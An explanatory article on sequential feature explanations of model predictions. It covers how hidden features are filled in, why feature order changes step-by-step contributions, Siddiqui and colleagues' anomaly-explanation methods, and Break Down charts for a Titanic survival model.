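# Sequential explanations of model predictions: explaining a decision by revealing input features one at a time

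## What it means to explain a prediction feature by feature

A machine-learning model takes an input made of separate pieces of information, called features, and returns an output. The features might be income, debts and years at the current address for a credit model, words for a text classifier, or pixels for an image classifier. The model's output for a particular input is its prediction, which can be a class such as "refuse", a probability or a score. Large models return predictions without reasons, but people who act on these predictions often want reasons, and sometimes the law requires them. In the United States, a creditor that turns down a loan application must send the applicant a notice listing the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses this notice as its case study.

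The usual way to explain a prediction by its features is an attribution, which gives each feature one number for its influence. A sequential explanation is instead an ordered list of input features, revealed (or removed) one at a time and offered as the reason for a prediction. The reader can watch the prediction, or their own judgement of it, change at each step. The features revealed up to a given step form a prefix. The name comes from *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015), in which an analyst sees the features of a data point that software has flagged as suspicious, one after another, until they can judge the point with confidence. Other researchers have developed much the same kind of explanation in different forms, such as charts that build up a prediction bar by bar, or searches that delete words from a sentence for as long as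 the prediction stays the same. Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they are computed after the fact for a model that wasn't built to supply them.

Ordering a list of features adds information, but it can also mislead. If a refused applicant sees their debts first and their income second, debts may seem to account for nearly all of the decision. If the order is reversed, income may seem to account for nearly all of it, even though every number in both displays is correct. It is therefore worth asking what the order is meant to convey about the model, and whether that is true.

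### Hiding a feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so they cannot run on only the first three. To show what a credit model with forty fields predicts after three features, whoever explains the prediction must decide what values to put in the other thirty-seven fields, and much of the explanation depends on that choice.

Suppose D is the full set of d features, x is the input, f is the model and S is the set of features revealed so far. The partial-input score v(S) is the model's output, or its expected output, when only the features in S are known. The score v(D) is therefore the ordinary prediction f(x), and v(∅) is the score with every feature hidden. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods, many of which had looked unrelated, use a score of this kind. Each method combines a way of hiding features, a model behaviour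 to track (such as the probability of a class or the size of the error) and a way of summarising the scores so that a person can read them. The summary is necessary because v has a value for each of the 2^d subsets of features, which means 1,024 values for ten features. An ordering adds one feature at a time, from the empty set to the full one, so with ten features it uses only eleven of those values.

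Three ways of hiding a feature are standard, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) sets them side by side:

- Put a fixed baseline value r in place of each hidden feature, so that v(S) = f(x_S, r). The baseline might be zero, the average income, a grey pixel, or a mask symbol where a word used to be.
- Average over the data. Fill the hidden features with values from randomly drawn rows, whatever the revealed features are, and take the mean output: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_hidden)]. The literature calls this marginal averaging.
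- Average conditionally on what is known. Use only cases that agree with x on the revealed features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

A baseline changes the question from "why this prediction?" to "why this prediction and not the one for the baseline?", so the answer depends on the baseline. If income is set to zero, the model scores an applicant who earns nothing, not one whose income is unknown. Baselines also produce off-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, such as a photograph with nine-tenths of its pixels blanked out. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained to rate the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask symbol produces the same input every time, so every explanation depends on the model's output for that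 symbol. The symbol never occurred in the sentiment data, so the designer's settings and the random starting weights largely determined that output.

Earlier critics objected that when hiding features lowers a model's output, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such distinction for a single trained model, because the features changed and the output changed with them. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while a score on a strange input may reflect accidents of training. This seems the better objection, and it suggests training the model on partly hidden inputs so that they are no longer strange.

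Averaging over the data removes the arbitrary baseline but can still produce unrealistic inputs, because a randomly drawn row can clash with the revealed features. If the revealed age is fifteen and the family details come from a random adult, the model may have to score one of the "teenage grandmothers" of *Rational Shapley Values* (2021). Drawing each hidden feature separately makes the problem worse, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), since the hidden values can then also clash with one another. These inputs may not bother someone who only wants to map the function the model computes, but they should probably concern someone who wants to know how the system treats real applicants.

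Conditional averaging uses only combinations of feature values that occur, provided analysts can work out which those are. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a model that estimates probabilities or expected values, it is the only way of hiding features that keeps the partial predictions consistent with both the laws of probability and the distribution of the data. In practice, few or no rows match x on several features at once, so analysts have to smooth or model the data, and a poor model reintroduces unrealistic combinations. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider the extreme case in which none of the values in x appear in any other row. Revealing any one feature then narrows the matching rows to x itself, so the first feature revealed gets all the credit for the change in the prediction.

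Conditional averaging also measures what a feature's value implies about the output, even if the model doesn't use that feature. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. In their data, x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, which is very rare, and otherwise y is 1 or 2 with equal chance. The average output is therefore about 2.5. Revealing x = 5 raises the expected output to 25, because y must then be 5, so x is credited with about 22.5. An auditor using this method to confirm that a lender's model ignores a protected attribute would be misled.

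*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) presents the two kinds of averaging as the alternatives in its title and argues that neither is right in general. That leaves the choice to the application, which is reasonable, but it means that a published ordering of features is incomplete without the rule used to hide them.

### Two features and two coins

A model small enough to work out by hand shows most of what can happen. It has two features, a and b, each 0 or 1, and its output is a AND b: 1 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the input to explain both are 1, so the prediction is 1. Let each hidden feature be a fair coin, independent of the other. (With independent features the two kinds of averaging coincide, so there is no need to choose between them yet.)

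With both features hidden, one of four equally likely combinations gives an output of 1, so v(∅) = 1/4. Revealing a = 1 makes the output depend only on b, so v(a) = 1/2. By the same reasoning, v(b) = 1/2. With both revealed, v(a,b) = 1.

If we reveal a and then b, a gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 and b gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Reversing the order swaps these values. The model treats the two features exactly alike, yet whichever feature comes second looks twice as influential as the other. The steps add up to 3/4 in both orders because the intermediate score cancels out.

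The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, gets rid of the order by averaging over all of them. Put the features in a random order, note how much feature i changes the score when it arrives, and take the mean over every possible order. As a formula,

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Here each feature gets (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 3/8. Nobody who reveals these features one at a time will ever see a step of 3/8.

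Covert and colleagues favour the Shapley value over the other summaries because of the properties it combines. The shares add up to v(D) − v(∅). Two features that change every set's score equally get equal shares, and a feature that never changes any score gets zero. Adding two score functions together adds their shares. No other rule does all of this. But these are guarantees about v, and v already contains the hiding rule, which is how the ignored feature x in the y² model can end up with a large Shapley value. Even the AND model gives different steps under different rules:

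| How the hidden features get their values | v(∅) | v(a) = v(b) | v(a,b) | First feature earns | Second feature earns | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coins | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Data in which b always equals a, conditional averaging | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The same data, marginal averaging | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

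The last two rows have identical attributions but opposite sequences. Under conditional averaging, the first feature determines the other, so the whole change in the prediction comes when the first feature is revealed. Marginal averaging runs the model on the combination a = 1, b = 0, which never occurs in this data, and the whole change comes when the second feature is revealed.

If the model computes XOR ("exclusive or") instead of AND, its output is 1 when exactly one of the features is 1. Both features are still 1, so the prediction is 0. With independent fair coins, v(∅) = 1/2, and revealing either feature alone leaves the score at 1/2 because the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first feature revealed therefore always contributes 0 and the second contributes −1/2, so each feature's Shapley value is −1/4. A reader who stopped after one step would conclude that the revealed feature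 has no influence.

In both models the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) point out in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* that interaction makes step-by-step contribution charts change with the order of the features. Correlated data can also make the charts depend on order, even when the model has no interaction. If the model computes a + b and b always equals a, conditional averaging gives v(∅) = 1 and v(a) = v(b) = v(a,b) = 2. Whichever feature is revealed first is credited with 1, and the second with 0.

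### Adding features and removing them

So far the order of features has been given, but in practice someone has to search for one. One method starts with an empty input and at each step adds the feature that raises the score most. Another starts with the full input and at each step removes the feature whose loss lowers the score least. Both methods are greedy, meaning that each step makes the choice that looks best given the earlier ones, without looking ahead. Finding the smallest set of features that reaches a given score can require checking all 2^d subsets of the d features, so greedy search is the usual compromise for all but small inputs.

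The first step up adds feature i to the empty set and measures v({i}) − v(∅). The first step down removes i from the full set D and measures v(D) − v(D without i). These two values can be completely different for the same feature. Suppose the AND model has a third feature c that it ignores, all three features equal 1, and hidden features are set to a baseline of 0. Adding a, b or c first leaves the output at 0, so the search has no basis for choosing a over c. Removing c first leaves the output at 1, while removing a or b first lowers it to 0, so the first step down distinguishes c from the features the model uses.

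Redundant features reverse this. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, use the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is masked, the second sentence still reveals the sentiment. In a search that starts from the full review, removing either clue alone may therefore have little effect, although either would be enough on its own. The two directions also reach off-distribution inputs at different stages. A search that adds features makes its first and most consequential choices on nearly blank inputs, while a search that removes them starts close to real data and reaches the nearly blank inputs last.

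### What an ordering can claim

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that looks sensible but has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them, and they prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to classifying methods as faithful or unfaithful.

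Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness by the model's behaviour on a particular input rather than its reasoning. They show that three common tests of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite ways, partly because the tests rest on different assumptions about what an explanation means. If that is right, we need to know what an ordering means before asking whether it is faithful. It may mean that a prefix is enough for the prediction (a sufficiency claim), that each step measures a feature's influence (a contribution claim), or that the model used the features in this order (a process claim).

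*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) includes a toy program that shows how the three differ. The program scores film reviews by checking for phrases in order. If the review contains "very good", it scores 0.9. If not, "nice" gives 0.7. If neither appears, "good" gives 0.6, and anything else gets 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7.

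A sufficient set is a set of features that, once fixed, keeps the prediction the same under stated changes to all the others. It is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. Suppose someone reveals "nice" and stops. If the stated change is deletion, "nice" is sufficient, because deleting every other word leaves the score at 0.7. "Good" and "nice" together are also sufficient, but not minimal, because "good" can be dropped. If the other words may change freely, "nice" is no longer sufficient, because changing the "was" before "good" to "very" raises the score to 0.9.

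Suppose someone shows "good, +0.6" and then "nice, +0.1" as a contribution claim. The numbers are right for that order, but in the other order "nice" gets +0.7 and "good" gets 0. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". Camburu and colleagues note that the Shapley values alone cannot show whether the program needs both words or could do without one. The minimal sufficient set shows this, but not that the program would use "good" if "nice" were missing. They treat the two explanations as equally correct answers to different questions, which seems right. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that explanations which score parts of an input usually assume that the parts contribute independently. This program violates that assumption, as do AND and XOR.

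As a claim about the program's process, "good" and then "nice" is false. The program checks for "very good", then for "nice", and stops, without ever checking for "good" on its own. We know this from reading the code and could not have learned it from v. If we replaced the chain of checks with a table that stores a score for every combination of words, every v(S) would stay the same, but there would be no order of checks to describe. Jacovi and Goldberg list the idea that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way among the assumptions behind existing tests, but they do not endorse it. If we accept that assumption, there is no separate process claim to defend; otherwise, we need evidence from the model's design or internal workings. Without that evidence, a post-hoc ordering can lead people to make the mistake Hase and colleagues describe, which is to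 think the model relied on these features to reach its decision when someone selected them afterwards.

Order dependence undermines the contribution claim when changing the order changes the size of the steps. If feature a contributes 1/4 in one order and 1/2 in the other, neither figure is *the* influence of a, so a chart of contributions has to be labeled with its order or show averages over orders. The sufficiency claim is unaffected because v(S) depends on which features are in S, not on the order in which they were revealed.

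Changing the order in which a search tries deleting features can also change which features it selects. Camburu and colleagues describe a second program that scores the taste of a beer. It gives the review "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6, which "good" and "refreshing" can each produce without the other. If the search tries deleting "good" first, it ends with "Tastes" and "refreshing"; if it tries deleting "refreshing" first, it ends with "Tastes" and "good". Either result shows that the remaining words are enough to produce the score, but not that they are the only reason for it or that the deleted word did not matter.

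A claim about the model's process is harder to refute in this way, because a model that uses its features in sequence has one actual order, and finding other possible orders doesn't disprove it. But if an explainer can produce several orders for the same prediction, the order it reports comes from its own search and isn't evidence of the order the model used. If each feature's contribution stays the same in every order, that isn't evidence of a sequence either, because a model that adds up independent features all at once would produce the same result.

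## Showing an analyst why a data point is anomalous

Anomaly detection is the search for data points that come from a different process than the rest, such as a few fraudulent claims among thousands of honest ones. Software can't observe which process produced a point, so it flags statistical outliers, some of which may be anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of an employee who copies and prints far more than usual. This employee is an outlier but may have a harmless reason, so a human analyst has to check the points that the software flags.

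The analyst usually isn't told why a point was flagged, and the point may have thousands of features. An analyst who overlooks the unusual ones may dismiss a real threat that the software caught. Siddiqui and colleagues introduced sequential feature explanations in their 2015 preprint to reduce this risk. Earlier researchers had ranked features or selected subsets of them, but had not considered revealing them one at a time to someone who could stop once they were sure. The 2019 journal version added an exact search for the best order and a proof that finding it is hard.

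### A model of the analyst

The detectors in this work estimate a probability density f from all the data. The density is high where data points crowd together and low where there are few, and the detector puts the points with the lowest density at the top of the analyst's list. The partial-input score is f(x_S), the density of the revealed values alone, which comes from integrating f over every value the hidden features could take. For a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, there is an exact formula for this. Nobody has to choose a baseline or run the model on an off-distribution input. (Statisticians call f(x_S) a marginal density. It is not the same as marginal averaging.)

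An explanation is an order of features E = (e₁, e₂, …), and E_i is its first i features. Siddiqui and colleagues measure its quality by the minimum feature prefix, the smallest number of features that a given analyst must see, in the order E, to detect that x is an anomaly. A smaller number is better, assuming that effort grows with the number of features. Measuring this requires an analyst, but the software has to choose an order before anyone has looked at x, so it needs a model of how the analyst will decide.

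The modelled analyst compares two hypotheses. If x is normal, its values come from the density f. If x is an anomaly, they come from a uniform distribution u, because the analyst doesn't know what anomalies look like. After seeing the first i features, E_i, the analyst computes the likelihood ratio f(x_{E_i}) / u(x_{E_i}) and declares an anomaly if it falls below a threshold. Since u is constant, this is equivalent to comparing f(x_{E_i}) with a threshold, so a good feature order makes the density fall quickly.

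A single threshold won't do for every step, because densities tend to shrink as features are added, even for normal points. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore define τ_i(E, α) as the density that a fraction α of the data falls below on the same i features. The smallest prefix is the first step at which x falls below it, or the total number of features if x never does:

SP(x, E, α) = min { i : f(x_{E_i}) < τ_i(E, α) }.

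Nobody knows how strict the analyst is, so the quantity to minimise is an average over possible values of α, the expected smallest prefix:

ESP(x, E) = Σ_α p(α) · SP(x, E, α).

In the experiments, α takes each whole percentage from 1% through 10% with equal probability. Suppose that 6.5% of the data has a lower density than x on the first feature, and 0.5% has a lower density on the first two. One feature is then enough for the four thresholds from 7% to 10%, while the six from 1% to 6% require two. The expected smallest prefix is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2)/10 = 1.6.

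Siddiqui and colleagues prove that finding the order with the smallest ESP is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. They show that a fast method for this problem would also give a fast way to solve vertex cover, a standard hard problem. In vertex cover, the task is to decide whether, on a map of towns joined by roads, some set of at most k towns includes at least one end of every road.

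In a variant of their construction, each town is a feature of x. Each data point is a copy of x with different values for the two towns at the ends of a randomly chosen road. The probability that a data point matches x on a set S of towns is the share of roads with no end in S, which is zero exactly when S includes an end of every road. If the analyst's threshold is just above zero, some order of revealing features convinces them within k features exactly when some set of k towns includes an end of every road.

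### Four greedy rules and an exact search

Because of this result, Siddiqui and colleagues turn to greedy selection. They propose four rules, where D is the full set of features and j stands for any feature not yet in the order:

- Sequential marginal: e_i = argmin_j f(x_{E_{i−1}}, x_j). At each step, add the feature that makes the revealed values rarest in combination.
- Independent marginal: sort the features by f(x_j), lowest first. This ranks each value by its own rarity and ignores combinations.
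- Independent dropout: sort by f(x_{D∖j}) − f(x), highest first. This ranks each feature by how much more normal x looks without it.
- Sequential dropout: e_i = argmax_j f(x_{D∖(E_{i−1} ∪ {j})}). At each step, remove the feature whose loss makes what is left of x look most normal, and show it next.

All four use the values of x to choose features, unlike rules based on information gain, which pick a feature before its value is known. All four also compare densities across features, and these densities depend on the units. Measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres divides its density by 1,000, so the features need a common scale first. The percentile thresholds in the ESP avoid this problem because they compare x with other points on the same features.

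If the features are independent, the density is a product of one factor per feature, and all four rules show the rarest value first. They can disagree only when some features depend on each other. Suppose x has three features with discrete values, so that f is an ordinary probability. The values of x₁ and x₂ each have probability 0.3, but they occur together with probability 0.001. The value of x₃ has probability 0.2 and is independent of the others. Assume that the analyst declares an anomaly whenever the probability is below 0.01, and that ties are broken in favour of x₁.

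| Rule | Order | Probability after one, two and three features | Features needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential marginal | x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.2, 0.06, 0.0002 | 3 |
| Independent marginal | x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.2, 0.06, 0.0002 | 3 |
| Independent dropout | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.3, 0.001, 0.0002 | 2 |
| Sequential dropout | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.3, 0.06, 0.0002 | 3 |

Sequential marginal reveals x₃ first because its value is the rarest on its own. The unusual pair, x₁ and x₂, is therefore complete only at the third step, although revealing those two features would have been enough. Independent dropout finds the pair because removing either feature makes x look far more normal. Sequential dropout starts well, but once it has removed x₁, x₂ no longer looks unusual.

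The best order here supports the claim that x₁ and x₂ are a sufficient set for "below 0.01", because their joint probability is 0.001 and no value of x₃ can raise it. This reasoning doesn't carry over to densities with a threshold that moves at each step. A contribution claim would be harder to defend. Siddiqui and colleagues intend earlier features to be more important, but x₁ and x₂ play identical roles, and x₁ comes first only because of the tie-break.

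Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the failure of greedy selection to a lack of submodularity, or diminishing returns. A function of sets is submodular if adding an item to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set. Greedy selection has a guarantee for such functions, but interactions between features can break submodularity, and Siddiqui and colleagues say that the order chosen by sequential marginal can then be arbitrarily far from the best one.

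In the example, x₂ multiplies the probability by 0.3 if it comes first and by 1/300 if it comes after x₁. Returns therefore increase when we measure them as ratios, which is how evidence adds up in a likelihood-ratio test. They diminish when we measure them as differences: x₂ lowers the probability by 0.7 if it comes first and by 0.299 after x₁. Differences always diminish for probabilities, but not for densities, which can rise when a feature is added. Diminishing returns guarantee that greedy selection achieves a fixed share of the largest possible drop, but this doesn't help the analyst, whose decision depends on the probability that remains. After two features, greedy selection has lowered the probability by 0.94, leaving 0.06, while the best pair lowers it by 0.999, leaving 0.001.

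The exact method is a branch-and-bound search, which explores a tree of partial orders and discards branches that can't contain the best one. For each partial order it computes two bounds:

- Completing the order with sequential marginal gives a full order with a known ESP, and the best completion can't be worse than that.
- For each α, either the partial order has already crossed the threshold, or the smallest prefix is at least as long as the partial order. Averaging these figures gives an ESP that no completion can beat.

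The search drops a branch if the branch's second bound is no better than the ESP of an order already found. The search starts from the sequential marginal order, so its result never has a worse ESP than that order. In the worst case it must still examine exponentially many orders, but on small data sets a search limited to 100 partial orders came very close to the best possible ESP.

### Results on 10,000 benchmarks

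Siddiqui and colleagues compared the rules on more than 10,000 benchmarks derived from seven labelled data sets with 3 to 11 features. Where the original data had classes, they treated some classes as anomalies and the others as normal points. The detector was an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures that did not use the labels.

The researchers used a simulated analyst instead of a person. For every non-empty subset of the features, they trained a random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) on the labelled data to estimate the probability that a point is normal from those features alone. A data set with ten features therefore needs 1,023 forests. The simulated analyst detected an anomaly when this probability fell to a threshold of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and the reported minimum feature prefix is the average over the three thresholds. The comparison covered only true anomalies that the detector had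 ranked in the top 10%.

Every rule beat random orders. The marginal rules were significantly better than the dropout rules on four of the seven data sets and never significantly worse. The gap was largest on the shuttle data set, where dropout did not do much better than chance. On a larger set of about 620,000 network connections with 45 features, the simulated analyst needed about one feature on average with either marginal rule and many more with dropout.

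Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that dropout gives a weak signal early on because removing a single feature often changes the density very little. Redundant features, like the two positive sentences in the film review, would have this effect. For example, two features might always have the same value as each other, and their value in x might occur in one of every thousand points. Removing either one leaves the density unchanged, so dropout would show both of them after an independent feature whose value occurs in half of all points.

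The sequential rules performed about as well as the independent ones, which is surprising because the sequential rules are meant to account for interactions between features. Only one data set showed a significant difference, a small advantage for sequential marginal. The researchers suggest that interactions matter little for detecting these anomalies. A simpler reason to expect similar results is that sequential and independent marginal always choose the same first feature, and on most of the data sets, about one optimally chosen feature was enough to convince the simulated analyst.

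The tie disappeared when the researchers replaced the density f with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, in effect giving the rules a perfect detector. Sequential marginal then often beat independent marginal, sometimes by a wide margin. On all but one data set, it also came very close to a reference method that picks the best feature set of each size, even if that means replacing features already shown. Requiring each prefix to contain the previous one therefore worsened the explanations only slightly on those data sets.

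Branch-and-bound search clearly improved on the ESP of sequential marginal on only two data sets, yeast and shuttle, yet on both the simulated analyst needed significantly more features with its orders than with the best greedy ones. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that what is rare under f differs from what marks a true anomaly, and that a more thorough search makes this mismatch worse. Branch-and-bound search did much better in the test with the perfect detector, which supports their explanation. It still did worse than sequential marginal on yeast in that test, probably because ESP is only a proxy for the minimum feature prefix.

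The orders with the lowest ESP describe the detector best, in the sense that they show most quickly why f is low at x. If they help the judge less than other orders do, then describing the detector accurately and helping the analyst are different goals, and the minimum feature prefix measures how well an order helps the analyst.

### What a simulated analyst can show about people

The forests measure how well a model trained on labelled examples can predict the label from the revealed values. A security analyst facing a new kind of attack has no such examples, but may know things that are not in the data. A person may therefore need more or fewer features than the forests do. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that a different type of simulated analyst might give different results, but they did not repeat the experiments with one.

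A more serious gap, in my view of the design's logic, would be easy to miss: the evaluation leaves out false alarms.

An analyst who called every point an anomaly after seeing one feature would get a perfect minimum feature prefix of one. The order of the features also makes false alarms more likely, because the marginal rules show the most suspicious value first. About 40% of normal points with ten independent features will have at least one value among the rarest 5% for its feature. An analyst who judges that value as if its feature had been chosen at random will be too suspicious. The forests will also overestimate the chance of an anomaly, because their training didn't account for how the features were selected. Siddiqui and colleagues say that clearing normal points is a different goal that would need new methods and a separate study.

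Neither version of the paper used human subjects. The workshop version by Siddiqui and colleagues concedes that human analysts could suit the purpose much better, but says that large experiments with them would require a separate study. The journal version proposes either recruiting experts or teaching ordinary participants the rules of an artificial domain.

At least one working analyst has received explanations from this method. In *Detecting Cyber Attacks Using Anomaly Detection with Explanations and Expert Feedback*, Siddiqui, Stokes and colleagues (2019) applied sequential marginal to network activity from more than two million computers. Their detector was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores a point by how few splits separate it from the rest. To hide a feature, they followed both branches of any split on it and weighted each branch by its share of the training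 data. The analyst saw three features per case, with the score of each prefix.

For one real password-guessing attack, the explanation begins with 79 failed network logons, which give a score of 0.54. Adding 145 incoming remote-desktop connections raises the score to 1.13, and adding a single distinct destination address raises it to 1.16. The score with all 23 features is 1.24. Since the rule starts with the most anomalous feature, the remote-desktop count can't have scored above 0.54 on its own, yet adding it raises the score by 0.59. The two features interact, so the researchers are right to warn against reading these figures as a breakdown of the overall score.

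The analyst's verdicts were also fed back into the detector. Over three rounds, true detections rose from 1 to 9 to 20, and false alarms fell from 11 to 4 to 0. But the detector itself changed between rounds, all the detections were of one type of attack, and there was no comparison group working without explanations. The result is good evidence that the feedback helped, but we can't tell much from it about whether the explanations helped.

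### Later measures and later detectors

The minimum feature prefix doesn't measure how the analyst's confidence changes before it reaches the threshold. Mokoena (2019), in *Why is this an Anomaly?*, plots the simulated analyst's probability that the point is anomalous after each feature, then divides the area under the curve by the number of steps. Two explanations in the thesis both take seven features to reach a threshold of 0.8 and eight to reach 0.9, but their areas are 0.67 and 0.46 because the first raises the probability much sooner. The area is a better measure if we don't know the analyst's threshold, but it still depends on a simulated analyst and covers only anomalies.

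Mokoena also drops the requirement that each set contain the previous one, so a search can replace x₃ with the pair x₁ and x₂ at the second step. The reader then has to follow a set that can lose features as well as gain them, which Siddiqui and colleagues had considered less usable.

Mokoena, Celik and Marivate (2022), in *Why is this an anomaly?*, report that two families of methods outperform the original sequential feature explanations. One searches for features using a detector's score. The other generates artificial outliers around the flagged point and selects the features that best separate them from ordinary data, without using the detector at all. The second family's feature order can be useful to an analyst, but it can't be taken to show why the detector flagged the point. The success of these methods is another sign that tests with a simulated analyst don't measure faithfulness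 to the detector.

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 divide the anomaly score among the features, and the size of each feature's share determines its place in the order. In *Flow-CAD* (2026), for example, the contributions add up to the raw score, and the largest indicates which column to inspect first. *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies* (2025) derives each feature's importance directly from the isolation forest score and leaves domain experts to decide whether an anomaly is a discovery or a known process.

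Lists of this kind can be long. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026), an average of 10.8 out of 20 features are needed to account for 80% of a flagged point's score. The paper calls this a short shortlist, but that seems too favorable a description for more than half the features. However, convincing an analyst takes less than accounting for most of a score, and the first one or two features may be enough.

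Other recent methods look for combinations of features. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) traces a score to directions in the feature space, each of which can involve several features. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026) ranks all points by their distance from the mean, adjusted for correlations, then removes a set of features from every point and ranks them again. The best explanation is the set whose removal moves the flagged point furthest down the list. If no set moves it far enough, the method returns none. Removing sets is a form of dropout that can identify a pair such as x₁ and x₂ in one step, but the number of sets grows quickly with the number of features, and 100 features make 4,950 pairs.

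## Step-by-step contributions for a Titanic passenger

Siddiqui and colleagues order features so that an analyst can decide quickly, but they don't divide the anomaly score among the features. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, introduced a chart that divides a prediction among the input features. Their method, Break Down, starts from the model's average prediction and reveals one feature at a time. The chart shows each change in the prediction as a bar, and the bars lead from the average to the prediction for that input.

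Gosiewska and Biecek apply Break Down to a random forest that predicts whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic from sex, age and ticket class. For a two-year-old boy in second class, the model puts the probability of survival at 0.964. They draw the chart in two orders. The contributions add up to 0.556 in both, so the average prediction must be 0.964 − 0.556 = 0.408, and the scores in between follow by addition:

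| Step | Sex, class, age | Score | Sex, age, class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | average prediction | 0.408 | average prediction | 0.408 |
| 1 | male: −0.190 | 0.218 | male: −0.190 | 0.218 |
| 2 | second class: −0.066 | 0.152 | two years old: +0.266 | 0.484 |
| 3 | two years old: +0.812 | 0.964 | second class: +0.480 | 0.964 |

The totals agree because the intermediate scores cancel, as they did with the two coins. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum:

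[v(e₁) − v(∅)] + [v(e₁, e₂) − v(e₁)] + … + [v(D) − v(e₁, …, e_{d−1})] = v(D) − v(∅).

This holds for any order and any model, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual bars mean what they seem to mean. A reader would conclude from the first chart that travelling second class slightly hurt the boy's chances, and from the second that it helped him more than anything else did. Both bars are correct, but they show different comparisons. The first compares males in second class, most of them adults, with all males, while the second compares two-year-old boys in second class with two-year-old boys in any class.

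The difference between the two age bars measures how much age and class interact once we know the sex: 0.812 − 0.266 = 0.546. The two class bars differ by the same amount, 0.480 − (−0.066) = 0.546. In terms of scores, both are

v(sex, age, class) − v(sex, age) − v(sex, class) + v(sex) = 0.964 − 0.484 − 0.152 + 0.218 = 0.546.

Almost all of the 0.556 rise therefore depends on the combination of age and class. In each chart, the combined effect appears under whichever of the two comes later.

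### How Break Down hides and orders features

Staniak and Biecek define the partial-input score as a conditional average but estimate it by marginal averaging. One of their examples shows the difference. They explain a model's rating of a Portuguese red wine from 11 chemical properties, and their output also lists the wine's true quality, which they had left in the data. The model doesn't use that column, so its contribution is zero. Conditional averaging would probably have given it a large share, as it did for the ignored feature in the y² model.

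The hiding rule also affects how people explain the Titanic chart. Gosiewska and Biecek explain the last step of the second order by saying that most children travelled in third class. If they used the same estimate as in the 2018 paper, the values for the hidden class came from passengers of all ages, so the explanation should refer to how many passengers travelled in third class rather than how many children did.

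Staniak and Biecek offer two greedy searches for choosing the order of features. At each step, the step-up search reveals the feature that moves the score furthest from the average prediction, up or down, while the step-down search hides the feature that changes the prediction least. In the wine example, the two searches give different orders but similar contributions.

A feature's place in the step-up order doesn't always match the size of its contribution. The wine's predicted quality is 5.03, against an average of 5.61. Alcohol comes first and lowers the score by 0.318, and volatile acidity lowers it by another 0.193. Citric acid has the third-largest contribution, +0.144, but comes last. Revealing it early would have moved the score back towards the average, which the search avoids because the first step lowered the score. The score falls to about 4.86 before the last few features raise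 it again, so a reader who stopped halfway would miss citric acid, the largest positive contribution.

Staniak and Biecek find greedy explanations faster to compute and easier to interpret than Shapley values, which seems fair for a model whose effects nearly add up. But even for this wine, the greedy search gives sulphates a contribution of −0.07, compared with a Shapley value of −0.19, and fixed acidity changes sign between the two methods. Staniak and Biecek acknowledge that the methods can point in opposite directions for more complex models, and that no method that splits a prediction into separate contributions works well when interactions are strong.

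### What the average over orders hides

Gosiewska and Biecek prove that a feature's Shapley value is the average of its bars in Break Down charts, with one chart for each order of the features. To explain the weights in the Shapley formula, they count the orders that give feature i the same bar. If S is the set of features before i and d is the total number of features, there are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i, times (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for coming first, 1/3 for coming last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of coming second.

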